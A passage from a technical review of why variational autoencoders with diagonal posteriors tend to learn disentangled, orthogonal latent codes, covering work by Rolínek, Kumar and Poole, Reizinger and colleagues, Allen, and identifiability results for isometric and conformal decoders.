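| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.20 ± 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.06 |

When the factors had equal scales, different runs rotated the square by different amounts. This is strong evidence that the VAEs were responding to the factors' variance, not their independence, because the factors were just as independent at a scale ratio of 1.0 as at 1.5, and linear ICA could have recovered them in either case.

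Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are close to the equal case, since moving a square one pixel sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it one pixel up. The noise argument alone therefore doesn't explain why a VAE separates them either.

### Replacing the diagonal posterior with a full Gaussian

Rolínek and colleagues compared a β-VAE with a diagonal posterior to one with a full covariance matrix. This is a cleaner comparison than that of Simon and colleagues, who used a flow posterior. Rolínek and colleagues also trained plain autoencoders.

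The distance to orthogonality uses the singular value decomposition of the decoder's Jacobian at each image. It measures how far the decomposition's initial rotation is from the nearest matrix that only reorders or flips the axes. With two latent variables, a rotation of 5 degrees gives a distance of 0.12, and the worst case, 45 degrees, gives 1.08. Larger distances are possible with more latent variables. Untrained decoders averaged 1.86 on dSprites, where the models had five latent variables.

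| Dataset and measure | β-VAE | Ordinary VAE | Plain autoencoder | VAE with full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, disentanglement | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| dSprites, distance | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.15 | 1.62 ± 0.03 | 1.73 ± 0.14 |
| Linear synthetic data, disentanglement | 0.99 ± 0.01 | – | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.31 |
| Linear synthetic data, distance | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – | 0.33 ± 0.18 | 0.34 ± 0.35 |
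| Nonlinear synthetic data, disentanglement | 0.73 ± 0.16 | – | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
| Nonlinear synthetic data, distance | 0.18 ± 0.02 | – | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
| MNIST, distance | – | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 1.93 ± 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), distance | – | 1.36 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 0.03 | 2.02 ± 0.08 |

The full-covariance model kept the β-VAE's noise, prior and weighted penalty, but on dSprites it scored 0.12 for disentanglement, closer to the plain autoencoder's 0.09 than to the β-VAE's 0.33. Its distance to orthogonality was also close to the plain autoencoder's on every dataset. Noise and a Gaussian prior therefore don't seem to be enough for disentanglement without the restriction on the noise's shape.

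The effect is only partial on more complicated images. On MNIST, the ordinary VAE's distance of 1.59 was lower than the other trained models' distances, but still closer to a random decoder's 2.11 than to zero. On the nonlinear synthetic data, the β-VAE was clearly more orthogonal than the plain autoencoder, but the disentanglement scores varied too much between runs to show convincingly that it also disentangled better.

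The plain autoencoders also help answer the earlier question of whether an average VAE run does better than a model without noise. Zietlow and colleagues repeated this comparison with ten seeds. On dSprites, β-VAEs had an average MIG of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for plain autoencoders. On 3DShapes, the averages were 0.60 and 0.06. The β-VAE's standard deviation on 3DShapes was 0.31, so individual runs were still unreliable, but a gap of 0.54 between the averages of ten runs is unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups gave their models as many latent variables as there were factors, a number that someone with unlabelled data wouldn't know.

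Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs with the same architecture and β = 4 on dSprites, and found that runs with a lower distance to orthogonality had higher disentanglement scores. The runs lasted 10, 30 or 50 epochs (passes through the data), so training length could account for some of the correlation if longer training improves both measures.

Allen repeated the comparison between diagonal and full posteriors on dSprites with ten latent variables, a range of β values and five runs per setting. Both MIG and column orthogonality broadly increased with β under diagonal posteriors but showed no clear trend under full posteriors. These results also fit the earlier rotation argument.

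### Limits of the theorem

In their theorem, Rolínek and colleagues minimise the sum over images of the logarithm of the extra error. The VAE objective has no such logarithm, but they added it so that they could describe every minimum with a formula. This is probably the least serious of the theorem's departures from real training, because they also proved that the best columns for a single image with its own precision budget are orthogonal even without the logarithm. The same must be true for the whole dataset, because however the images share the total budget, the best solution must minimise each image's error given its share.

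The approximation that the decoder is linear near each code matters more. It is good only if the decoder curves little over the range of the noise. A larger β widens that range, so the approximation is least accurate for the high-β VAEs in some of the best-known demonstrations. Allen replaces it with an exact identity that includes the decoder's curvature and averages over the full distribution of noisy codes.

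The theorem also holds the noiseless part of the reconstruction error fixed and lets the encoder's means change only by rotating together with the decoder. In real training, both parts of the error change together, and a network might reconstruct the images better with a code whose columns aren't orthogonal. The theorem doesn't show which effect would be larger.

*Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (Sorrenson, Olischläger and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without fixing the means. For a given likelihood, the ELBO is highest when the encoder's posterior matches the exact one. If the decoder is nearly linear over the range of the noise, the exact posterior can be diagonal only if the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are approximately orthogonal. But this argument assumes that training finds a decoder for which the match is almost perfect, and such a decoder may not exist.

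The theorem of Rolínek and colleagues chooses the best rotation separately for each image. A real VAE has one decoder for all images, so these rotations have to fit together into a single set of coordinates. With two latent variables, coordinate lines can always follow the preferred directions within a small region, although this may require stretching the latent space as well as rotating it. Sorrenson and colleagues show that with three or more, the preferred directions can twist from point to point in a way that no coordinates can follow. A VAE then has to compromise between images, even with unlimited capacity and training time.

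## What does the VAE objective reward when the decoder is nonlinear?

Rolínek and colleagues had to simplify the VAE objective to cover nonlinear decoders. Three later analyses start from the whole objective. One is an approximation for small noise, one is a limit as the noise vanishes, and one is an identity that holds for any amount of noise.

### Averaging out the noise

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, turned the β-VAE objective into one with no random draws:

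1. They approximated log *p*(*x*|*z*) near the encoder's mean μ by a quadratic function of the code *z*.
2. They averaged this function over the noise. The linear part vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The quadratic part leaves ½ tr(*H*Σ), where *H* holds the second derivatives of log *p*(*x*|*z*) at μ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.
3. They found the Σ that maximises the result, which is Σ<sup>−1</sup> = *I* − *H*/β.
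4. They put this Σ back into the objective.

Many decoders use units that are linear in pieces, such as ReLUs, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. If the pixel noise also has variance 1, *H* equals −*J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|x - \mathrm{Dec}(\mu)\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\beta}J^\top J\Big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error of a plain autoencoder. The second keeps the codes close to zero, and the third penalises a decoder whose output changes a lot when the code changes slightly.

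None of these terms favours particular axes, because rotating the code doesn't change a determinant. The reason is that step 3 allows the noise any covariance matrix. If the noise has to be diagonal, the best variance for latent variable *j* is 1/(1 + ‖*c*<sub>j</sub>‖²/β), and the last term becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\|c_j\|^2\Big).$$

By Hadamard's inequality, this sum is at least as large as the determinant term, and the two are equal only if the columns are orthogonal. Kumar and Poole introduced the sum as an upper bound that takes less computation, but it is also the exact term that appears in their approximate objective when the noise is restricted to be diagonal.

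For the earlier decoder with columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 1.15 when β = 1. A 45-degree rotation gives both columns a squared length of 2.5 and raises the sum to 1.25. With unrestricted noise, the penalty is 1.15 in both orientations. Unlike the argument of Rolínek and colleagues, this calculation doesn't need a fixed precision budget and covers latent variables that are neither active nor passive.

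The quadratic approximation is good if either the noise or the decoder's higher derivatives are small. It can still fail for ReLU networks when the noise moves a code from one linear piece of the network into another, because an expansion around the mean leaves out the bend between them. Kumar and Poole checked the approximation on 5,000 held-out MNIST digits, using a network with smooth units. The noise-free objective stayed close to the real one over a wide range of β, though the difference grew with β.

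They also trained models on CelebA using the sum, with one randomly chosen column at each step. The generated faces had about the same FID as those of a β-VAE. FID measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones, so we can't infer from these scores whether the two methods learn similar latent variables.

Kumar and Poole got more direct evidence by changing the shape of the noise. They trained VAEs on MNIST, allowing noise to be correlated within groups of two or three latent variables but not between groups. In many cases, *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J* had roughly the same block pattern as the inverse covariance matrix of the noise, so columns of *J* from different groups were close to orthogonal, while those in the same group didn't have to be. The ordinary diagonal posterior is the case where each group has only one latent variable.

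In a smaller experiment, Kumar and Poole generated 4,000 two-dimensional points from two Gaussian factors and trained VAEs for different lengths of time. With diagonal noise, the runs that reached the highest ELBOs all had the same orientation, up to reordering and flipping the axes. They point out that this is compatible with the large differences between seeds that Locatello and colleagues found, because real runs may stop short of the best ELBO. The disentanglement scores may also penalise harmless changes to the latent code.

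### The limit of very little pixel noise

In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) studied what happens as the variance of the pixel noise, τ², approaches zero. They assumed the encoder is flexible enough to output the best mean and diagonal noise for every image.

Reizinger and colleagues began by proving that the encoder approximately inverts the decoder. The encoder's mean for an image approaches the code that the decoder would map to exactly that image, and the variances of the encoder's noise shrink in proportion to τ². Earlier work had relied on this property, which they call self-consistency, without proving it.

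They then derived a formula for the ELBO in this limit:

$$\text{ELBO}(x) \to \log p(x) - c_{\text{IMA}}, \qquad c_{\text{IMA}} = \sum_j \log\|c_j\| - \log|\det J|,$$

where *J* is the decoder's Jacobian at the code for *x*. The quantity *c*<sub>IMA</sub> is the IMA contrast. The name comes from independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021 and which assumes that different factors move the observation in orthogonal directions. The contrast is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise.

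A shear is a simple example. Let raising z<sub>1</sub> move the output by (1, 0) and raising z<sub>2</sub> move it by (1, 1). The columns have lengths 1 and √2, and the determinant is 1, so

$$c_{\text{IMA}} = \log 1 + \log\sqrt{2} - \log 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35.$$

The best diagonal encoder therefore leaves the ELBO about 0.35 nats below the log-likelihood for every image. Rotating the code by about 32 degrees makes the columns orthogonal, with lengths of about 1.62 and 0.62. Their product is 1, so the contrast falls to zero. The rotation doesn't change the likelihood under a Gaussian prior.

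With two latent variables, the contrast equals −log sin φ, where φ is the angle between the columns. It is 0.14 at 60 degrees, 0.35 at 45 degrees and 1.75 at 10 degrees, and it grows without limit as the columns become parallel.

The penalty caused by noise remains even as the pixel noise variance τ² approaches zero, because the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact posterior shrink at the same rate and their shapes still differ. For the earlier linear decoder rotated by 45 degrees, the gap was 0.18 nats at τ² = 0.25. It rises to 0.22 nats, that decoder's IMA contrast, as τ² approaches zero.

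Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2020 that a VAE in this limit maximises the exact log-likelihood, as a normalizing flow does. If Reizinger and colleagues are right, the two objectives differ by the contrast, which would help explain why ordinary flows disentangle poorly.

The theorem requires as many latent variables as pixels and a decoder that maps codes to observations one-to-one. Real image models have far fewer latent variables than pixels. VAEs trained on dSprites, for example, usually have about ten for 64-by-64 images, which have 4,096 pixels. Such a decoder can't reproduce every possible image, so there may be no exact code for the encoder's mean to approach. Its Jacobian also isn't square, so it has no determinant. Reizinger and colleagues used ½ log det(*J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*) in place of log |det *J*| to measure orthogonality in their image experiments, but left an extension of the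 theorem to future work.

### Tests of the limit

To check the formula, Reizinger and colleagues built a small network whose columns were not orthogonal and generated data from it. They then used the same network as a VAE's decoder and trained only the encoder, so the log-likelihood and the contrast were known and constant. As they reduced the pixel noise variance from 0.1 to 0.00001, the ELBO approached the log-likelihood minus the contrast.

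They also trained encoders and decoders together on 60,000 samples, with 20 seeds for each noise level. The encoder's noise variances shrank in proportion to τ², as predicted. Its means also approached the decoder's inverse, but not quite at the predicted rate. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this may be because the encoder has limited capacity or because training is difficult with a very large reconstruction term.

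Other experiments tested whether a lower contrast goes with better recovery of the factors. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each latent variable with a factor and averages the correlations, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. One experiment generated observations from three factors using a Möbius transformation, which is nonlinear but preserves angles, so the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere. VAEs with less pixel noise had a lower contrast and recovered the factors better. When Reizinger and colleagues added a linear map that made the columns non-orthogonal, recovery got worse.

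They then trained an ordinary VAE on pictures of simple shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best model, the correlations with the true factors were 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for both vertical position and colour, and 0.933 for size. Recovery tended to improve during training as the contrast fell.

These recovery results are weaker evidence than the fixed-decoder test. The picture experiment left out shape and rotation, which are harder to represent, and its pixel noise variance was 1, which may be far from the limit. In both experiments, the prior also had the same non-Gaussian shape as the distribution of the true factors. Rotating the code would have changed that prior, so the prior could have helped determine the axes, along with the diagonal posterior.

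### A dispute about the proof

Allen (2024), in *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, argues that the proof of the limit is invalid. (The paper's 2026 revision is the work introduced earlier as *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*.) Allen makes three objections:

- One step assumes that the difference between two squared lengths is at most the square of the distance between the vectors. This is false for the numbers 3 and 2, because 3² − 2² = 5 but (3 − 2)² = 1.
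- The next step assumes that the square of a difference is at most the sum of the squares. This is false for 1 and −1, where the square of the difference is 4 and the sum of the squares is 2.
- A later step drops a term that depends on the decoder's curvature, and Allen objects that this term could be arbitrarily large.

The objection about curvature seems the weakest, because Reizinger and colleagues explicitly assume that the decoder's second derivatives are bounded. Under that assumption, the dropped term shrinks as the noise decreases.

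The two inequalities are false, but the limit probably holds without them. Expanding the square correctly adds a cross term between the linear and curved parts of the decoder's response to noise. If the decoder's second derivatives are bounded, the average of this term is at most of order τ³. The objective divides it by τ², so it still vanishes as τ approaches zero, but the error bound would be of order τ instead of the theorem's τ². The fixed-decoder experiment also supports the limit. Reizinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

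### An exact identity

Allen avoids both the quadratic approximation and the limit by using a result that Opper and Archambeau published in 2009. If a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ maximises the β-VAE objective for an image, then

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[H(z)\big].$$

This looks like the formula of Kumar and Poole, but they evaluate the second derivatives *H* only at the encoder's mean, whereas the identity averages them over the whole cloud of codes. For a decoder with Gaussian pixel noise, it becomes

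$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^\top J - \sum_i r_i K_i\Big],$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the error in pixel *i* at code *z* and *K*<sub>i</sub> is the matrix of second derivatives of that pixel's value. The first part of the bracket describes how the latent variables move the output, and the second part describes the decoder's curvature. With a linear decoder there is no curvature, and for β = 1 the identity gives the exact posterior covariance of probabilistic PCA.

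The identity applies in full only if the encoder can use any covariance matrix. An encoder with diagonal noise can always match the diagonal entries, but the other entries match only if the average on the right-hand side is itself diagonal. For the shear with β = τ² = 1, the right-hand side is

$$I + J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best diagonal encoder uses variances of 1/2 and 1/3, but it can't match the off-diagonal 1 in the posterior precision matrix. This mismatch lowers the ELBO by ½ ln(6/5), or about 0.09 nats. Rotating the code by 32 degrees removes the mismatch.

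Diagonal noise favours decoders with orthogonal columns but doesn't guarantee them. Allen (2024) makes the same point in *Disentangling Disentanglement*, a summary for a wider audience, and adds that training pushes towards such decoders if they exist.

### Two conditions on the decoder

Allen defines disentanglement as a property of the distribution of the decoder's outputs. The distribution has to split into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by a single latent variable. For a decoder that is continuous, one-to-one and differentiable almost everywhere, with independent latent variables, Allen proves that this happens if and only if two conditions hold at almost every code:

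- **Orthogonality:** the directions in the latent space that the Jacobian stretches, known as its right singular vectors, lie along the latent axes. This is the same as having orthogonal columns.
- **Separate stretching:** each singular value, which is the amount of stretching along one of these directions, depends only on its own latent variable.

The stretching condition matters because stretching lowers the probability density. If the decoder stretches z<sub>1</sub> by a factor *s*<sub>1</sub>, the density along that direction is *p*(z<sub>1</sub>)/*s*<sub>1</sub>. If *s*<sub>1</sub> also depends on z<sub>2</sub>, so does this density, and the two parts aren't independent.

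Suppose a decoder takes a dot's distance *r* from the centre of a canvas and its angle θ, and outputs the dot's coordinates (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ). Raising *r* moves the dot outwards, and raising θ moves it around the centre. These directions are always at right angles, so the orthogonality condition holds. But the stretching condition fails because the column for θ has length *r*, since turning by one degree moves a distant dot further than a near one.

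By Allen's definition, this code isn't disentangled, even though a person could easily name both latent variables. The example also contradicts Allen's December 2024 summary, which treats orthogonal columns as sufficient. The revised paper corrects this by adding the stretching condition.

### Averages and individual codes

The two conditions have to hold at individual codes, but the identity involves only an average over each image's cloud. That average can be diagonal even when the individual matrices are not. For example, two columns of constant length might meet at 80 degrees in one half of a cloud and at 100 degrees in the other. Their inner products would cancel, so the average would be diagonal although the columns are never orthogonal.

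Another problem is that the curvature term could cancel an off-diagonal entry of *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*. Allen rules this out by assuming that *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J* and the curvature term are each diagonal throughout a neighbourhood of the encoder's mean. Orthogonality then follows in that neighbourhood, and separate stretching follows to a first approximation.

The dot example shows how much these assumptions matter. If the true angle is θ<sub>0</sub>, the off-diagonal entry of the curvature term is proportional to sin(θ<sub>0</sub> − θ), which is zero only when the noisy angle θ equals θ<sub>0</sub>. But if the encoder centres its noise on θ<sub>0</sub>, positive and negative values are equally likely, so the entry averages to zero. Since the columns are also orthogonal, diagonal noise satisfies the identity exactly. There is then no mismatch for the objective to correct, even though the stretching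 condition fails.

So the pressure towards separate stretching seems much weaker than the pressure towards orthogonality. Allen accepts that the identity is only loosely linked to the two conditions, and suggests this may partly explain why disentanglement varies so much between runs.

### Diagonal and full posteriors compared

Allen also measured the two parts of the identity separately in the dSprites experiment where MIG and orthogonality broadly increased with β only under diagonal posteriors. *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J* was clearly closer to diagonal than the curvature term. This fits the argument that the averaged identity does more for orthogonality than for separate stretching. Both parts were less diagonal when Allen used a full posterior or lowered β to 0.001.

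Allen also introduced an axis alignment score, which measures how much of the mutual information between latent variables and factors lies in the largest entry of each row and column of the table. For the earlier example of a disc with two positions and two sizes, the aligned code scores 1 and the rotated code scores 0.5. The score followed the same pattern as MIG for both kinds of posterior.

On CelebA, Allen measured how much the picture changed from one end of each latent variable's range to the other. With diagonal posteriors, the latent variables split fairly sharply into those that changed the picture and those that barely did. With full posteriors, the effect declined gradually from one latent variable to the next. At β = 4, individual latent variables of the diagonal model controlled background shade, face direction and lighting, while the full model mixed such properties more.

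Reconstructions and generated samples were of similar quality for both kinds of posterior, so a failure to learn the images doesn't explain why the full-covariance model mixed the properties. This supports the view that diagonal noise affects the orientation of the code more than the images the model can generate, although the CelebA comparison relies partly on judging images by eye.

### Why a larger β helps and blurs

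The product βτ² in the identity shows that raising β is equivalent to assuming noisier pixels. Allen extends this equivalence beyond Gaussian noise. Dividing the objective by β shows that a β-VAE behaves like an ordinary VAE with likelihood *p*(*x*|*z*)<sup>1/β</sup>, up to a normalising constant. When β is above 1, this likelihood is flatter, so it penalises errors less.

The codes also become noisier when the pixels are assumed to be noisier. If a latent variable's column has squared length 4 and τ² is 0.04, the optimal standard deviation for that variable is about 0.10 at β = 1, 0.20 at β = 4 and 0.37 at β = 16. As the standard deviation grows, the code distributions for similar images overlap more. Mathieu and colleagues identified control of this overlap as the main difference between a β-VAE and an ordinary VAE.

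Reconstructions blur when the clouds of different pictures overlap. Suppose two pictures show the same disc a few pixels apart. A code in the overlap between their clouds could have come from either picture, but the decoder can output only one image for it. The image with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of the two, which blurs the disc's edges. Allen illustrates this with a 2018 experiment by Rezende and Viola, in which the data were points arranged in small circles. As β rose, neighbouring points first merged into their average, then whole circles collapsed to their centres, and at β = 60 every point had the same reconstruction.

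Allen conjectures that overlap also explains why a larger β helps disentanglement. Wider clouds extend the pressure towards diagonal derivatives over more of the latent space, and a code that lies in several clouds is under pressure from several images at once. But with wider clouds, the identity also averages over a larger region, so it is less informative about individual codes. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

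The penalty derived from Kumar and Poole's work suggests a simpler reason. It favours orthogonal decoder columns but competes with the reconstruction error, and β changes the relative size of the two. For a decoder with columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) and a pixel noise variance of 1, the table shows how much rotating the code by 45 degrees increases the penalty. The increase is in the same units as the reconstruction term.

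| β | Best noise variances before rotation | Cost of the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0002 and 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.71 and 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.96 and 0.99 | 0.01 |

When β is tiny, almost any improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty for a badly oriented code. When β is very large, both latent variables are nearly pure noise, so their orientation hardly matters. The objective favors a well-oriented code most strongly at intermediate values of β. This fits Higgins and colleagues' finding that codes were entangled when β was either too low or too high. However, the calculation keeps the decoder fixed, and a real decoder would change with β.

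Reizinger and colleagues show that their limit theorem extends to β-VAEs as βτ² approaches zero, but raising β moves a model away from that limit. They leave open whether the limit describes the settings people use in practice. When βτ² is small, the contrast is still a good description of what the objective rewards, but the table suggests that the reward is too small, relative to the reconstruction error, to influence training much.

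If a large β finds good axes and a small β gives sharp pictures, it makes sense to start high and finish low. Allen tested this on dSprites with three schedules:

| Schedule | Disentanglement | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 throughout | Best of the three | Blurry |
| β = 0.001 throughout | Poor | Good |
| β lowered exponentially from 1 to 0.001 | Good | Good |

The last two schedules end with the same objective but produce different codes, so the final value of β doesn't determine the result on its own. The model likely learned its axes while β was high and then faced little pressure to rotate them in later training. Allen judged these results from sample pictures and tables of mutual information, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does. AnnealedVAE, which takes a similar approach, was not consistently better than the other methods in the much larger experiment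 by Locatello and colleagues.

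## Are orthogonal directions the true factors?

A decoder with orthogonal columns can fit the data perfectly even though its latent variables mix the true factors. Suppose pupils take two tests. One unit of coaching adds 2 points to the first score and nothing to the second, while one unit of reading ability adds 1 point to each. Coaching, *w*<sub>1</sub>, and reading ability, *w*<sub>2</sub>, are independent standard Gaussians. The matrix that maps these factors to the scores has columns (2, 0) and (1, 1), which meet at 45 degrees.

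A linear VAE with a diagonal posterior learns orthogonal columns anyway, because its latent variables follow the principal directions of the scores:

$$z_1 = 0.85w_1 + 0.53w_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.53w_1 + 0.85w_2$$

Its decoder has the columns (2.23, 0.53) and (−0.20, 0.85). The latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, and the decoder reproduces the distribution of scores exactly. More data or longer training wouldn't help, because every code that separates coaching from reading ability has a lower ELBO.

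Non-Gaussian factors wouldn't help this VAE either. If coaching and reading ability were uniformly distributed, the data would form a parallelogram, and linear ICA could recover the two factors from its edges. But the ELBO of a linear VAE depends on the data only through their means and covariances, so the VAE would learn the same mixture.

Diagonal noise therefore explains why VAEs prefer orthogonal directions, but not why those directions should be the true factors. The two can match only if the process that produced the data is orthogonal, and even then they don't always match.

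### Two orthogonal descriptions of the same dots

Suppose a program draws a dot whose coordinates *x* and *y* are independent standard Gaussians. Raising *x* moves the dot sideways and raising *y* moves it up, so the columns are orthogonal. A second program uses the distance *r* and angle θ from the earlier dot example, whose columns are orthogonal too. If the second program samples *r* and θ from the right distributions, the two programs produce exactly the same cloud of dots:

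$$p(x, y) = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}, \qquad p(r, \theta) = r\,e^{-r^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}$$

The density of *r* and θ is a function of *r* times a constant, so distance and angle are independent, as *x* and *y* are. But neither *x* nor *y* alone determines the distance, so orthogonality and independence together do not identify the factors of this cloud.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf generalise the example in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. They prove that any round distribution with a smooth density, in any number of dimensions, has an orthogonal description with independent factors, given by suitably spaced polar coordinates. In three or more dimensions, there are infinitely many such descriptions, because the pole for latitude and longitude can be placed anywhere.

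Allen's second condition, that each column's length depends only on its own latent variable, again excludes the polar pair. The probability per unit of length around the circle is 0.16 at distance 1 but 0.08 at distance 2, and respacing *r* or θ can't remove this dependence on distance. The Cartesian pair passes because both of its columns have length 1 everywhere. But any rotation of the Cartesian axes also passes, so this condition leaves the axes of a round Gaussian undetermined.

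### Wrong answers that orthogonality excludes

Gresele and colleagues proposed orthogonality as a way to exclude the standard counterexamples to nonlinear ICA. They motivate it with the example of a party, where each speaker's position determines how that voice reaches the microphones, and nobody arranges the speakers to suit one another. In this view, a code whose columns are far from orthogonal looks like a suspicious coincidence.

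The argument is weak with two microphones, because two people need only stand close together to produce nearly parallel columns. It is stronger in high dimensions, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 pixels are typically within about 1 degree of perpendicular. But real factors don't change pixels at random, so this is a reason to expect orthogonality only when their effects are unrelated.

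The Darmois construction, which replaces each variable with its percentile among data points that match on the earlier variables, generally fails the orthogonality test. With two variables, changing the second component moves only *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the second column of the Jacobian has the form (0, *c*). The first column is orthogonal to it only if it has the form (*a*, 0). Each observed variable would then depend on a single component, so the observed variables would already be independent.

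In the earlier example with *x*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>, the true columns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Like the true solution, the Darmois solution has uniform, independent components, but at *w* = (0.2, 0.6) its columns are (1.25, −0.63) and (0, 1.6), which meet at 117 degrees rather than 90.

Requiring orthogonal columns also rules out most uses of the trick behind the impossibility theorem, which makes the factors Gaussian, rotates them and changes them back. Suppose that moving and resizing a disc change the picture by equal amounts in orthogonal directions. With the entangled disc code, the columns meet at a right angle for the central, medium disc. They meet at about 118 degrees for the disc further to the right, because the percentile steps to and from the Gaussian stretch position and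 size by different amounts there. The trick still works if the factors are already Gaussian and their columns have equal lengths, because the percentile steps then don't stretch either factor.

Ruling out the known wrong answers doesn't prove that no others exist. Full identifiability had not been proved for orthogonal decoders when Reizinger and colleagues linked VAEs to this assumption in 2022, as they note. Researchers have since obtained stronger results by adding restrictions.

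### Decoders that preserve lengths

A local isometry preserves small distances as well as angles, so the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal and all have length 1. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an example, because the paper bends but distances along it stay the same. In 2021, Horan, Richardson and Weiss showed that the factors are identifiable when the decoder is a local isometry. Buchholz and colleagues build on this result.

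The main step compares the true decoder *g* with a learned decoder *g̃* that fits the same data:

1. Take a true code *w*, draw its picture with *g*, and find the learned code for that picture. This gives a function *h* = *g̃*<sup>−1</sup> ∘ *g* from true codes to learned codes.
2. Since both decoders preserve small distances, *h* does too.
3. A function that preserves small distances between two spaces of the same dimension can only shift, rotate or reflect the whole space.
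4. The remaining problem is linear ICA, which has a unique solution if at most one factor is Gaussian.

Step 3 shows how restrictive the assumption is. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if the data have as many dimensions as the code, every local isometry is an affine function, so the assumption adds nothing to linear ICA. Pictures have many more pixels than factors, so they can lie on a curved surface. But it must be a surface that could be flattened without stretching, which allows a rolled sheet but not a piece of a globe.

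Smooth decoders that meet Allen's two conditions are local isometries, except that their latent variables may be unevenly spaced. If each column's length depends only on its own latent variable, we can replace that variable with the distance the picture travels as the variable changes. All the columns then have length 1 and remain orthogonal.

Allen uses this structure to prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose the true and learned decoders both satisfy the two conditions, have independent latent variables, and produce the same distribution on the surface of noiseless pictures. The log-density on that surface then curves separately along each factor's direction. If these curvatures differ at almost every point, the data determine the directions up to order and sign, because they are the eigenvectors of the log-density's matrix of second derivatives. If both models have standard Gaussian latent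 variables, each factor is also determined up to sign. With other independent priors, its values may also be respaced.

The theorem applies to a Gaussian cloud with variances 4 and 1 because the second derivatives of the log-density, −0.25 and −1, are different. For a round Gaussian with unit variance, both are −1, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not cover two factors that are uniformly distributed along the distance the picture travels, because the log-density then has no curvature in either direction. Linear ICA could recover such factors from the edges of the square they fill, so Allen's curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary.

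The condition on column lengths is a bigger limitation for pictures. A disc four times as wide has about four times as many pixels along its rim, so moving it one pixel changes about four times as many pixels, which makes its position column about twice as long. Position and size therefore fail Allen's second condition, even though their columns are orthogonal and they are the two factors most people would name.

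The theorem also assumes that the VAE has learned a decoder that meets both conditions, and does not prove that training will find one.

### Decoders that preserve angles

A conformal map preserves angles but can scale different regions by different amounts, as a Mercator map does with countries. At any one code, the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal and equally long, but their common length can vary from code to code.

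Buchholz and colleagues proved that conformal maps are identifiable when there are three or more independent factors, at most one is Gaussian, and the densities meet a mild smoothness condition. The data then determine the factors up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale. The result also holds if each factor may be respaced, as long as no conformal map of two or more Gaussian factors could have produced the same data.

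The proof again compares two decoders through the function *h* that maps one decoder's codes to the other's. This function must also be conformal. By Liouville's theorem, in three or more dimensions *h* can consist only of shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale, possibly combined with an inversion that sends *w* to *w*/‖*w*‖². Inversion turns most flat surfaces into parts of spheres, so it can't turn one box of factor values into another. For unbounded factors, inversion preserves independence only for densities that can't integrate to 1. Inversion is therefore ruled out for both kinds of factors, which leaves the linear case.

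With two factors, conformal maps are much more flexible and can transform one rectangle into another in many ways. Buchholz and colleagues still prove identifiability when each factor has a bounded range and a density that neither approaches zero nor grows without limit. The corners of one rectangle must then map to the corners of the other, which leaves only shifts, changes of scale, reflections and quarter turns.

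Real decoders are unlikely to satisfy any of these equations exactly, but there is some reason to expect small violations to cause small errors. Buchholz and colleagues cite results from the theory of elastic solids showing that a function whose Jacobian is close to a rotation at every point is close to one fixed rotation. Buchholz and Schölkopf studied approximate local isometries in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025). Orthogonal maps in general have no known guarantee of this kind.

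### Orthogonal decoders in general

Orthogonal maps are a much larger class than conformal maps, because the columns of their Jacobians can have different lengths. For example, four factors can form two pairs, each with its own two-dimensional conformal map. The polar example shows that at least some orthogonal maps are not identifiable.

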